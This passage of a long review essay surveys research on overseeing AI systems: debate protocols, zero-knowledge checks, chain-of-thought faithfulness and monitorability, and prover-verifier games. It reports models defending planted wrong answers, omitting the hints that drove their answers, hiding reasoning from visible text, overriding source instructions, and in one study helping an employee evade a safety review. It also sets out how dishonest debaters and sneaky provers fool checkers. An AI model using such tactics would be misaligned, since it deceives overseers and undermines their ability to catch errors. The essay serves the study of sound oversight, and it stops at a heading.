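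On GPQA, Haiku accepted right answers far more often than wrong ones. But on the harder questions it accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones, so its approval was no evidence that an answer was right. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check difficult claims and challenged only the ones it partly understood. A human overseer could easily do the same.

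They also told Sonnet the correct GPQA answers and instructed it to defend wrong ones. Haiku accepted 12 of 198 defences, or 6%. When they also told Sonnet that it faced a smaller model and should keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18. Haiku had accepted 15% of the wrong answers Sonnet gave in good faith. That rate was probably higher because honest mistakes are concentrated on hard questions, while the deliberate ones covered the whole set. An overseer who catches most planted errors may therefore catch a smaller share of the errors a system actually makes.

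These figures don't test the theory, because the checking model chose its own questions, kept no score and could accept an answer without asking anything. The runs also provide no evidence about how reliably people carry out checks, and c depends on that reliability. Zhang and colleagues propose an experiment to measure it, which would give people the same claims and the same total time, and compare a single overall review with a series of small checks.

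### A simulator nobody has built

The 2025 paper's title describes a zero-knowledge protocol, and its abstract says that the conversation between user and model can be extended to one. Zhang and colleagues prove only that if a simulator can already imitate the full conversation without access to the model, the point at which the organiser stops reveals nothing more. It might have done so because her score determines when she stops, but one can cut the simulator's transcript short by the same rule.

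They do not construct the simulator. Bob could write Alice's answers about the coloured sheet himself, but the physician can't write the diagnostic tool's reply to "Why isn't this lupus?" because she doesn't know the answer. A simulator would also have to reproduce the model's lapses. Which questions a model answers badly can depend on its training and on documents the user never sees, and the imitation would have to be convincing whatever that training and those documents were.

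A simulator exists for the schedule and the matrices, but only because there is no secret to protect. An honest model just reads out records or does arithmetic that the user could have done herself. Zhang and colleagues call this privacy "vacuous".

So nobody has shown that a conversation in which a language model defends its reasons can be zero-knowledge. The physician will probably learn something from one, but not necessarily why the diagnosis is right. Even when a debate reaches the correct verdict, the AI systems can choose what else they convey, as Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*.

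### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In debate, a second AI system points to the error, so the person doesn't have to ask hundreds of random questions. This works only if the second system can find the error. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often prevent that by building an argument that both sides know is wrong but in which neither can locate the mistake.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has publicly factored. A fast test shows that it has factors other than 1 and itself, without finding them. A dishonest debater who claims it has no such factors picks a suitable number X and argues as follows.

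1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X.
2. It has no prime factor larger than X.
3. Therefore it has no prime factors.

The honest debater knows that one of the first two statements is false but can't say which. If she guesses, the dishonest debater splits her chosen range in two and repeats the trick. To pick the right half every time, she would have to factor the number. The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about her argument by saying that the proof behind the fast test must contain a mistake somewhere. Both arguments are long, and nearly every step the judge examines is correct.

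Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool anyone for long, because a judge can learn that testing whether a number has factors is much easier than finding them. They were more worried by the physics questions in their experiments, such as those about icebergs and a ball on a string. As far as they could tell, a debater could build an argument of this kind for every question they studied.

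They also describe a procedure in which the debater picks a smaller claim that is probably true if her answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The claim must sound like something an honest person would say, and it must help her case. She argues that it is true and that it supports her answer, then defends it by the same procedure. After many rounds, either she is defending something true or she has collected enough plausible falsehoods to argue for almost anything.

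Honest arguments can look much the same. Barnes and Christiano wrote out two, and less than half of each took about 30 steps. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single step, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask of a person.

Experts often know things for reasons they can't spell out to a beginner. A physicist may see the answer at once, using concepts and instincts from years of practice. To convince a layperson, she has to build a long argument out of simpler steps, which may look nothing like her own thinking. If someone slips an error into that argument, her expertise may not help her find it. Barnes and Christiano expect the same of AI systems. So even an honest system might give a human judge an argument that the judge can follow but that doesn't reflect how the system knows the answer.

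### Estimates in place of a search

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) describes a new form of debate that removes the need to find the flaw. One AI system, the prover, defends an answer, and another, the estimator, estimates how likely each part of the argument is to be true.

1. The prover breaks its claim into smaller ones.
2. The estimator gives a probability for each of them.
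3. The prover picks one whose probability it says is wrong, and says whether the figure is too high or too low.
4. The chosen claim becomes the new subject, and the process repeats until a person can judge the claim directly.

In each round, a judge compares the new probabilities with the one the estimator gave earlier for the claim they support. The prover gains points if they are inconsistent in the direction it predicted, and loses points if it predicted the wrong direction. In the last round, the person's own verdict replaces the new probabilities. The stakes grow each round, so a win in one round outweighs all earlier losses.

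Suppose a dishonest prover divides the possible factors of RSA-2048 into 1,000 ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. The estimator answers that a factor must exist, but gives each range only a small chance of containing it. To score, the prover has to name a range where this estimate is badly wrong. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so it nearly always picks an empty range, where the estimate was almost right, and the estimator defeats the argument without finding the factor.

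Brown-Cohen and Irving report a general version of this result. With modest extra computation, an estimator can produce probabilities that the prover can't tell from the truth. A lying prover then guesses no better than a coin flip and earns almost nothing on average, while an honest prover can earn a small reward.

To win, an honest prover needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. Otherwise, a dishonest estimator could change each probability slightly and get the conclusion entirely wrong without any obvious inconsistency. A chain of 100 steps that must all be right is unstable, because if each step independently has a 99% chance of being right, the whole chain has only a 37% chance. In a reply to Brown-Cohen and Irving, Barnes pointed out that this requirement excludes any proof that needs every step to be correct.

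An argument can be stable if it rests on many independent pieces of evidence, so that a few can fail without changing the conclusion. But someone has to know that the pieces are independent. Three medical studies that drew on the same patients may look like three pieces of evidence when they should count as one.

The honest prover must also know whether its own smaller claims are true, and the two systems must know much the same things. In the discussion of the protocol, Irving said that a much stronger prover could steer the argument in ways its opponent couldn't counter. He also accepted that consistent human biases could spoil the result before the debate began. His example was AI safety research, where people love to think a new scheme will work.

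If an argument is unstable, the protocol still discourages lying, but an honest prover may be unable to win. Barnes therefore thought that the result should not much change people's views of how serious the problem was, and that the new protocol did not solve her original examples. She had wanted a way to accept the honest arguments among those that might hide a flaw, since anyone can avoid being fooled by ignoring them all.

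*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives a protocol with stronger guarantees for the same class of stable problems. It proves that honesty is the best strategy on each individual question, whatever the other side does, while the 2025 result holds on average over many questions.

In a version of their example, a prover says that a statistical assumption is sound because most of the 99 papers on the subject support it. If the prover claims that 66 support it but most of the 99 oppose it, at least 17 of the 66 must be mislabelled. The opponent can pick one of the 66 at random and has about a one-in-four chance of exposing a false label. If the prover claims that only 50 papers support the assumption, a single mistake could reverse the conclusion. The opponent can then object that the argument is too sensitive, and the prover loses at once.

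The opponent doesn't need to know which papers are mislabelled, but its chance of success shrinks each time the argument branches. If the claim about each paper rests on 99 smaller claims, and each of those on 99 more, there are 970,299 claims at the bottom. A single debate catches a lie with probability at least 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4, or 1 in 64, so about 190 debates bring the chance of missing it below 5%. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better on such problems if the only way to learn how the human judge decides is to ask her questions.

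In this theory, the judge's answer is correct by definition. If she instead gets one question in 100 wrong, an honest prover would win all 190 debates only about 15% of the time. She could allow a few losses, but she would then need many more debates to tell an honest prover, who would lose about one in 100, from a liar, who might lose only one in 40. She faces the same tradeoff as the conference organiser, although debate has made it far milder by reducing nearly a million questions to a few hundred.

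No one yet knows whether people can use such protocols on the questions that matter. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) leaves for later work the "fuzzy" tasks that no program can score, although oversight is most needed there. Barnes would like experiments in which well-trained human judges study each question in depth. She would evaluate a protocol by whether the judges reach the right answer very reliably, which is a much harder test than whether they do slightly better than judges without it.

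## What a prover controls when it explains its answer in words

A system that explains its answer in ordinary language chooses which true things to mention, but a prover that follows the rules of a zero-knowledge protocol has no such choice. Its messages reveal only that its claim is true, so they can't change the verifier's mind about anything else. If Alice wanted Bob to think the coloured sheet was valuable, she couldn't suggest it by answering "turned" or "not turned".

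A prover that breaks the rules could encode a message in choices that are supposed to be random, such as the colour swaps in the graph-colouring proof. But a verifying program that runs only the prescribed checks would ignore the message. A person reading an explanation has no such protection, even if they check that every sentence is true.

### True reasons that leave out the main one

Suppose the physician asks an AI tool which of two blood-pressure drugs to prescribe. The tool recommends drug A and explains that it is taken only once a day and causes slightly fewer headaches than drug B. Both statements are true, and A is the right choice. But the tool picked A because a blood test shows that the patient has weak kidneys, which B could damage further. Its explanation doesn't mention this.

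The physician confirms both reasons and prescribes A. A month later the patient asks to switch to B, which is cheaper. The physician thinks he would lose only a little convenience, so she agrees. If the tool had given her only its recommendation, she would have had no reason to think the drugs were nearly equivalent and might have looked into B before switching. The explanation was accurate and supported a correct answer, but it led her to a harmful decision.

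To find the deciding reason, she could rerun the tool with normal kidney results. If it then recommends B, the kidney results decided its recommendation, whatever the explanation said. This test can miss a reason when two reasons are each enough. If another of the patient's medicines also ruled out B, the tool would still recommend A. The test also finds only reasons she thinks to check.

Researchers use the same idea to study explanations. They change one thing in a model's input, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the explanation mentions what they changed.

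### How often models leave out what changed their answer

Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In an early experiment described in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), reordering the options in multiple-choice questions reduced models' accuracy by up to 36%. The written reasoning contained arguments for whichever option the model had picked and no mention of the order.

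In later experiments, a model answers a multiple-choice question, then gets the same question with a misleading hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If it switches to C, the hint presumably caused the change, and a faithful account would mention it. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. They also trained a model with rewards for correct answers. According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), this made its reasoning more faithful at first, but the improvement soon levelled off.

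Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the experiment to 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint across 41,832 runs. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged the hint between 39.7% of the time (Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% of the time (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). These figures are rough, because three ways of scoring the same cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

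Misleading hints produce wrong answers, which an overseer might catch. In the drug example, the answer is right but the reason is hidden. For that case, Young cites Cornish and Rogers, who tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If other models behave like this, their explanations may be least complete when their answers are right, and an overseer who only looks for mistakes would not notice.

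What an overseer can learn also depends on which text she sees. Reasoning models write a long private draft, often called thinking text, and then a shorter answer for the user. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young took 10,506 cases where a model had given the wrong answer suggested by a hint, and searched both texts for words related to the hint.

| Where words related to the hint appeared | Cases | Share |
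|---|---|---|
| In the thinking text and the answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Only in the thinking text | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Only in the answer | 48 | 0.5% |
| In neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the best overall record in *Lie to Me*, but in 92.5% of its cases the hint words appeared only in the thinking text. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 answers contained the hint words, although 93% of its thinking texts did. Qwen3.5-27B was the most open of the 12 models, but the words still appeared only in its thinking text in 19.6% of its cases.

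Where models mentioned a hint also depended on the type of hint. When they followed the professor, they usually said so in both texts, but when the hint was information they weren't supposed to have, such as a leaked answer key, they mentioned it in the thinking text alone 62.7% of the time.

Keyword search is crude because a word like "pattern" or "source" can appear for unrelated reasons, and a model can refer to a professor without using the word. Some of the wrong answers may also have been ordinary mistakes that happened to match the hint. But the gap between the two texts is too large for these problems to explain easily, at least for models like GPT-OSS-120B.

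Planted hints are artificial, so Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for hidden causes in ordinary use. Their system collects 30 responses to each prompt, picks out something odd and runs 5 to 15 experiments to find the cause. In one case a user had asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a script with a function that picks a random number. Given 10 and 2, the function returns a whole number from 2 to 11, but Gemma wrote "2 to 9" in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

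Another model had helped an employee secretly get around a safety review. The experiments traced this to a line in the model's instructions telling it to be "direct, honest, and bold". Most of the models answered without writing out their reasoning first. When Karvonen and colleagues tested models that did write out their reasoning, they again found many behaviours whose cause was hard to predict from it.

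Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether looking inside a model would help. They gave an AI agent a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked it to predict whether the change would alter the model's behaviour. Three tools that translate a model's internal activity into words or labelled features did not improve the agent's predictions. The tools' output often included both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never indicated that one led to the other. So for now, an overseer who doubts an explanation will probably learn more by changing the input, which cost the researchers about one or two dollars per investigation.

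None of this shows that models leave things out on purpose. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes models' limited control over their written reasoning as reassuring for safety. A model with little control over its reasoning can't easily use it to deceive anyone. But the physician with the two drugs is misled in the same way whether or not the tool left out the kidney problem on purpose.

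### Reasoning that readers can't follow or never see

An overseer who gets the full reasoning may not be able to read it. Developers often train models to reason by rewarding only correct final answers. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, show why this puts no limit on how strange the reasoning can become. If x is a question, y its correct answer and z the written reasoning, then the expected reward is

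$$R=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_z \pi(z\mid x)\,\pi(y\mid x,z)\Bigr],$$

where π is the probability that the model writes something. The sum runs over every possible reasoning text, so a text matters only through how often it leads to the right answer. A private code that works as well as English earns the same reward. Training a model to imitate a fixed set of worked examples does put a limit on the drift, because a model that strays too far from the examples stops matching them.

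Sullivan and Koller also prove that capping the drift caps the reward, and suggest that developers may therefore be unable to keep reasoning readable without making models less capable. This doesn't follow from the theorem. Their measure of drift is

$$\mathrm{LD}=\mathbb{E}_x\sum_{z,y}P(z,y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{P(z,y\mid x)}{\pi(z,y\mid x)},$$

where P is the probability that a person would write that reasoning and answer. People sometimes give wrong answers, so P is above zero for those. As a model stops giving them, π falls towards zero in the denominator and the drift grows without limit, even if the model reasons in perfect English. The theorem therefore shows that a very accurate model must differ from people, but not that its reasoning must be hard to read.

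Sullivan and Koller trained three small models on school arithmetic problems, both by rewarding correct answers and by having them imitate worked solutions. They then had other small language models guess the answer from the beginning of each reasoning text, without seeing the question. For Llama and Gemma, the reasoning was harder to follow after training with rewards, even when the versions compared were about equally accurate. In one example, a Llama model trained with rewards confused the price of a dog with the price of grooming it.

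Qwen's reasoning stayed about as readable with either method. Qwen could already solve about 61% of the problems before training, so training with rewards mostly taught it to stop writing once it had answered. Sullivan and Koller conclude that language drifts when a model has to learn something new, which would be worrying for frontier models. But they tested only three models, each with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and had no human readers.

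Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected about 84,000 reasoning texts from 12 larger models and measured how well two much weaker models could solve the same problems after reading part of each text. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate but came second to last at helping the weaker models. More accurate models were somewhat less helpful overall, but Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 tied for third in accuracy and ranked first and third in helpfulness. Both wrote long, repetitive texts, which might help a weak model but tire a person.

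Roytburg and colleagues had to leave out GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash because the models' developers gave outside users only summaries of the reasoning. A model's written reasoning may already omit what drove the answer, and a summary may then omit part of what the model wrote. Outsiders can't measure this second loss without the full text. Young's results suggest it could be large, since a reader who saw only the final answers would have missed most of the mentions of hints.

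The full text may also become less useful. Pachocki and colleagues (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, 2026) studied how well OpenAI's models solve problems without written reasoning and how well they can control its content. They found that better base models need written reasoning less, and that some kinds of training increase control over it. They consider both measures imperfect but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. In September, Constantin (*Astra appears to think without showing its work*, 2026) reported that safety researchers thought OpenAI's newest model was already doing less of its reasoning in visible text. Extra training may reverse some of this decline, since Bakker and Anwar (*Monitorability Is Trainable*, 2026) found that it can make written reasoning more informative about a model's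 output.

### People who rely on a single adviser

Omissions matter less if people can make up for them with their own research. Researchers study whether they can with a setup called consultancy, in which one adviser argues for an answer and a less knowledgeable judge decides whether to accept it. According to Zhang and colleagues, judges in experiments from 2023 and 2024 did worse with a single adviser, who had to defend a wrong answer half the time, than with two debaters. Human judges made many of their mistakes because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

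A real AI system usually argues for its own best answer rather than an assigned side, and people know that it is often correct. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested this more realistic case with 106 freelancers. Each answered 48 two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. They gave a first estimate, read an answer from GPT-4, researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate. They knew that most but not all of the AI's answers were correct. The actual share was 75%.

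After about 16 hours of research each, the participants were correct about 74% of the time. They would have done just as well by accepting every answer. When GPT-4 was wrong, they became more confident in its answer after reading it, and more confident still after doing their own research. Many explained that they had found nothing that contradicted the AI. The research helped somewhat, because their confidence rose less when the AI was wrong than when it was right, but it rarely exposed an error.

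Half of the participants also received six suggested research questions from GPT-4 to help them check its answer. They were no more accurate than the others. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 had answered incorrectly, experts thought that only 39% of its suggestions would help a beginner find the right answer. One participant looked up each suggestion, found that the results agreed with GPT-4's answer and took this as confirmation. Like the physician who checked the once-a-day dose and the headaches, this participant had checked points that the adviser selected.

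Talking to the adviser may not help either. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people discussed difficult questions with GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, but people who had talked to it were right 69% of the time. Another group also saw the model's best argument for each side and scored 73%, which was not clearly different from the model's score.

An influential 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a chatbot did better than people or the chatbot alone. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its transcripts, they found that on factual questions people were right most often when they hadn't talked to the chatbot at all, and less often the longer they talked. Harder questions probably led to longer conversations, so this doesn't show that talking caused mistakes. But it fits with people answering the questions they knew and trusting the chatbot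 on the rest. That strategy raises scores without any skill at judging arguments, and it offers no protection once the AI knows more than the person about everything.

None of these experiments shows that the explanations were to blame. In the study with 106 freelancers, everyone read GPT-4's arguments, and no group saw its answer without them. People might have trusted the answer alone just as much, since they knew the AI was usually right. Better evidence comes from a 2024 fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues, which Zhang and colleagues describe. Explanations from a language model made people faster but also led them to accept convincing wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues also cite 2025 work by Jin and colleagues suggesting that explanations tuned to sound plausible can mislead users.

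### The case for showing only a checked verdict

If explanations can mislead people who are trying hard to check them, an overseer might be safer without explanations. Zhang and colleagues take a step in this direction with a protocol that limits the adviser's influence. The user can ask for clarification and use the reply to decide what to check next, but even a convincing reply doesn't raise the score that determines whether she accepts the claim.

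Their user still reads everything the model writes. In a stricter version of the idea, a program would carry out the checks and show the overseer only whether each claim passed, which would leave the system almost no room to steer her. With a zero-knowledge proof, even someone who ran the program and read its records would learn nothing else. The physician would learn that drug A was suitable for her patient, but she would not see anything about headaches that might lead her to think drug B was nearly as good.

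This works only if a sound check exists. Otherwise the overseer sees only a recommendation and must again trust an adviser who is usually right. It also matters who chooses the claims. Suppose there are ten true facts in favour of each drug, and the tool proves only the ten that favour A. Every proof is sound and reveals nothing beyond its claim, but the selection misleads her just as an explanation could. The overseer therefore has to choose the question herself before the system starts proving things.

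But she might settle on the wrong question. Suppose the hospital defines a suitable drug as one that lowers blood pressure and doesn't interact with the patient's other medicines, but omits the effect on his kidneys. The tool could then correctly prove that drug B is suitable by this definition. The physician would have nothing to question if the tool only told her that B had passed, but she might ask about the patient's kidneys if it explained that B would lower his blood pressure and was safe with his other medicines.

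In principle, she could notice the gap by reading the definition instead, since a zero-knowledge proof doesn't hide the claim. This is easy with two conditions, but a realistic definition might have hundreds, and it is hard to notice what is missing from a long list. A short explanation about one particular patient may remind her of something the list would not.

Explanations do sometimes reveal that a system has answered the wrong question. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes an experiment in which models were told to stay faithful to a source text but sometimes overrode it. In 65.1% of Claude's reasoning texts, and 96.7% of those on safety and social topics, the model argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. Someone who knew the instruction could see that Claude was judging the source instead of following it, but the same reasoning looked responsible to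 anyone who didn't. When GPT-4o overrode the source, its reasoning typically discussed the structure of the document and never mentioned the change, so reading it would not have revealed the override. DeepSeek-V3 followed the source most often, with 81.3% of its reasoning texts classed as faithful.

An overseer could therefore let explanations count against an answer but never in its favour. She would accept a claim only if it passed the checks, then read the explanation for signs that the question was wrong. This would stop a persuasive explanation from getting a false claim accepted. But it wouldn't have helped the physician who read that drug A was more convenient and caused fewer headaches. Drug A would have passed any sound check, and the physician would still have agreed to the switch a month later.

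## Training AI systems to give answers that people can check

The physician can't change the diagnostic tool's explanations, but the tool's developers could train it to write ones that are easier to check. Zhang and colleagues study people who review a fixed model's answers, and contrast this with methods that use checking to change the model. The best known of these methods is the prover-verifier game, which Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues used the game to train large language models and then tested the models' outputs on people.

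### A helpful prover, a sneaky prover and a small verifier

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), by Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI, used grade-school maths problems with known answers. In one example, Aliya is 3 years old, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45.

The prover and the verifier both came from the GPT-4 family, but the prover's initial training used about a thousand times as much computation as the verifier's. Both were also lightly trained on maths texts, including solutions written by people. Each round of the game has two stages.

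1. The researchers train the verifier on a mixture of right and wrong solutions. It gives each solution a score, and training pushes it to score right solutions above wrong ones for the same problem.
2. They train the prover by reinforcement learning, in which it writes many solutions and the kinds that earn high rewards become more common. Its instructions tell it to be either helpful or sneaky. The helpful prover's job is to write right solutions that the verifier scores highly, and the sneaky prover's job is to write wrong ones that the verifier scores highly.

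The reward compares each solution z with the others that the prover wrote for the same problem in the same role. If V′(z) is the verifier's score for z minus the average score of that group, then

$$R(z)=\begin{cases}V'(z) & \text{if } V'(z)>0 \text{ and the answer suits the role},\\ -V'(z) & \text{if } V'(z)>0 \text{ and it does not},\\ -1 & \text{if } V'(z)\le 0.\end{cases}$$

The helpful prover is supposed to give right answers and the sneaky prover wrong ones. Suppose four of the helpful prover's solutions score 5, 3, 2 and 2 for how convincing they are, an average of 3. The top solution gets a reward of 2 if it is right and −2 if it is wrong. The other three get −1 each, even if they are right, because they are no more convincing than average.

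In the next round both models start again from their original state. Only the verifier's training material changes. It now includes solutions from the latest prover, so a trick that worked in one round is less likely to work in the next. In OpenAI's examples, the sneaky prover of round 1 correctly works out that Shawna is 9 and then writes that 5 times 9 is 36. By round 3 its arithmetic is perfect, and a reader can catch the error only by checking the solution against the question. The prover multiplies Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which makes Shawna 15 and her father 75.

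The verifiers also became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers to attack them, and these provers generally needed more training to fool verifiers from later rounds. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's computation, no attack on verifiers from after the initial round succeeded within the 8,000 training steps allowed. But the researchers tried only a few kinds of attack, so this result is weaker than classical soundness.

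The method worked only with certain verifier sizes and rewards. With a verifier 10,000 times smaller than the prover, the prover wrote nonsense. For example, one solution to the problem about Shawna's father concluded that he had paid 385 dollars. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, and the solutions were again hard to read. A different reward, which ranked a suitable answer above a convincing one, made the helpful and sneaky provers write in recognisably different styles. The researchers suspect that the verifier then learned to spot the style instead of the errors.

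Like Hammond and Adam-Day, Kirchner and colleagues prove that an equilibrium of their game corresponds to a complete and sound check. But their theorem puts no limit on the verifier's ability. A verifier that could solve every problem itself would be complete and sound if it just compared the prover's final answer with its own, so the prover would not have to give any reasons. Any useful reasons in the solutions are there because the researchers chose a verifier too weak to check the answers without them.

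### Forty-five seconds per solution

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained the same prover while rewarding it only for right answers. It became much more accurate, but it began to work through each problem in several ways, and its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible.

The researchers then asked 75 contractors to judge whether solutions were right. The contractors had 45 seconds for each one, could not use a calculator or scratch paper, and saw a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions. The researchers collected 15,983 judgements and excluded four contractors who did no better than chance.

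According to OpenAI, people made nearly twice as many errors when checking solutions from the model trained only for right answers as when checking less optimised ones. With the prover-verifier game, people checked solutions faster and more accurately over successive rounds. By the end, the helpful prover had become better at maths, and people judged its solutions about as well as those of the original model, which had learned from human writing.

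The prover trained to give checkable answers did not become as accurate as the prover rewarded only for right answers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts their accuracies at 60% and 80%, respectively, and OpenAI says the game achieved half of the possible improvement. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax.

Some of the tax may come from the experiment's setup. The prover had to find the answer and convince the verifier in the same piece of writing, and Kirchner and colleagues think this may have made their estimate too pessimistic. The helpful and sneaky provers were also a single model with different instructions, and the helpful one became less accurate towards the end of each round, perhaps because the model was also learning to write wrong solutions.

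The main human study covered only the helpful prover's honest mistakes. Evidence about deliberate deception comes from an earlier pilot with 10 contractors, who caught fewer of the sneaky prover's errors in later rounds. They saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results. If the decline in detection is real, training that makes a model better at explaining right answers also makes it better at defending wrong ones. A developer need not release the sneaky version, and Kirchner and colleagues suggest using it to train models that look for errors.

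### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could solve the problem and another could turn its draft into a readable solution. Kim and Lee built such a system in February 2026. They trained a solver, based on Llama-2-7b-chat, only to get right answers, and then left it unchanged. A translator based on the same model receives the problem and the solver's draft, which it rewrites as a clean solution. The verifier is a smaller model, Qwen2-1.5B.

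The translator also has two roles. In the sneaky role, it sees the right answer and must argue for a different one. In the helpful role, it must end with the solver's answer, even if that answer is wrong. Kim and Lee call the helpful translator "faithful", but they mean only that its final answer matches the solver's, not that the translation reflects how the solver reached that answer.

For each problem, the translator writes four versions in the same role. The reward for each version depends on v, which is the verifier's score for that version minus the average score of the four, rescaled.

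| Role | Final answer | Verifier's score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either | Breaks the rule for the role | Any | −2 |
| Either | Follows the rule | Average or below | −2 |
| Sneaky | Wrong, as required | Above average | +v |
| Helpful | Same as the solver's, which is right | Above average | +v |
| Helpful | Same as the solver's, which is wrong | Above average | −v |

The last row is meant to discourage convincing translations of wrong answers, but does so poorly. With only four versions, v cannot exceed about 1.7, so even the most convincing version of a wrong answer loses less than an unconvincing one, which loses 2. The translator therefore has no incentive to make the solver's mistakes easy to see.

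Kim and Lee prove that the verifier and the two translators are at an equilibrium exactly when the helpful translator always keeps the solver's answer, the verifier accepts all of that translator's correct translations, and the verifier rejects every solution with a wrong answer. As before, the theorem allows a verifier that does not require reasons, and it does not guarantee that training will reach an equilibrium.

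They tested the system on 1,024 problems.

| System | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's version of the single-prover game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the legibility tax almost disappeared. This was easy to achieve because the translator is given the solver's answer and instructed to end with it. The single-prover game did far worse than in OpenAI's experiment. Kim and Lee acknowledge that their prover could not do rough work before writing its solution, which may have lowered its accuracy.

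They did not test the translations on people. Their evidence of better legibility is that the translations generally became shorter and better organised, and one of their examples shows why this is not enough. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total. The solver works out that today's figure is 126 and adds 42 to get 168. The translator includes this addition before training, but after eight rounds it leaves the addition out and goes straight from 126 to the answer, 168. The sneaky translator's version has almost the same steps but gives the answer as 126, and the missing addition is the one step that would show a reader which answer is right.

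### Readers who are weaker models

Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, made a model's reasoning more useful to weaker models without losing accuracy. They cut off the reasoning at a random point 30% to 90% of the way through and had a smaller model finish it. They rewarded the original model when the smaller one reached the right answer, in addition to the usual reward for its own answer. On a standard set of maths problems, the original model's accuracy rose from 71.0% to 77.0%, compared with 76.2% after ordinary training. On harder competition problems, it rose from 9.8% to 14.8%, compared with 11.6%.

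This training has no sneaky role, so the smaller model never has to resist a misleading argument. Reasoning that is easy to continue may still be easy to check, but Roytburg and colleagues found that this depends on the subject. In maths, weak models, which can redo a line of algebra, raised fewer false alarms when they checked reasoning that was easier to continue. For graduate-level science questions, which can depend on facts a weak model doesn't know and so can't check, the link disappeared once the researchers controlled for the length of the reasoning.

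*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) directly measures whether explanations help a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. It sorts answers into four groups by whether the answer was right and whether a reader had judged it correctly without an explanation. The score is the reader's accuracy with the explanation, averaged over the four groups, so a reader can't score well by accepting everything a usually accurate model writes.

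On grade-school maths, rewriting explanations as numbered steps, in more formal language or in simpler language lowered the score for all three models tested, by up to 0.08. The effects on harder maths problems were small and mixed. Explanations became more useful when the rewriting added information. For maths, a model compared the explanation with other attempts at the same problem and pointed out where they disagreed, which raised the score by 0.02 to 0.08. For factual questions, having a stronger model mark doubtful claims helped.

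If this is right, a translator that works only from the solver's draft may do little to expose errors, however clearly it writes. But Zhu and colleagues prompted a model to rewrite the explanations rather than training it against a verifier, so a trained translator might do better.

Their scores also come from language models acting as readers. In a smaller test with 19 students, people judged answers correctly 83.6% of the time without an explanation and 80.9% of the time with one. Each figure rests on about 150 judgements, so the difference could easily be chance. The students were already good at these problems, so they had little to gain from an explanation. Language models that answered without reasoning first were right 55% of the time without explanations and 85% of the time with them.

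People's impressions are easier to collect but less informative. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, asked 100 people to rate one of four kinds of reasoning on a five-point scale. The raw reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 scored 3.46 for how easy each step was to follow, while summaries of it scored 4.54. Yet three of the four models the researchers trained performed best when trained on the raw reasoning. This supports writing one text for the model and another for the reader. But the participants only gave ratings, so the study can't show whether they would have noticed a mistake in a summary.

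### The route taken and the route shown

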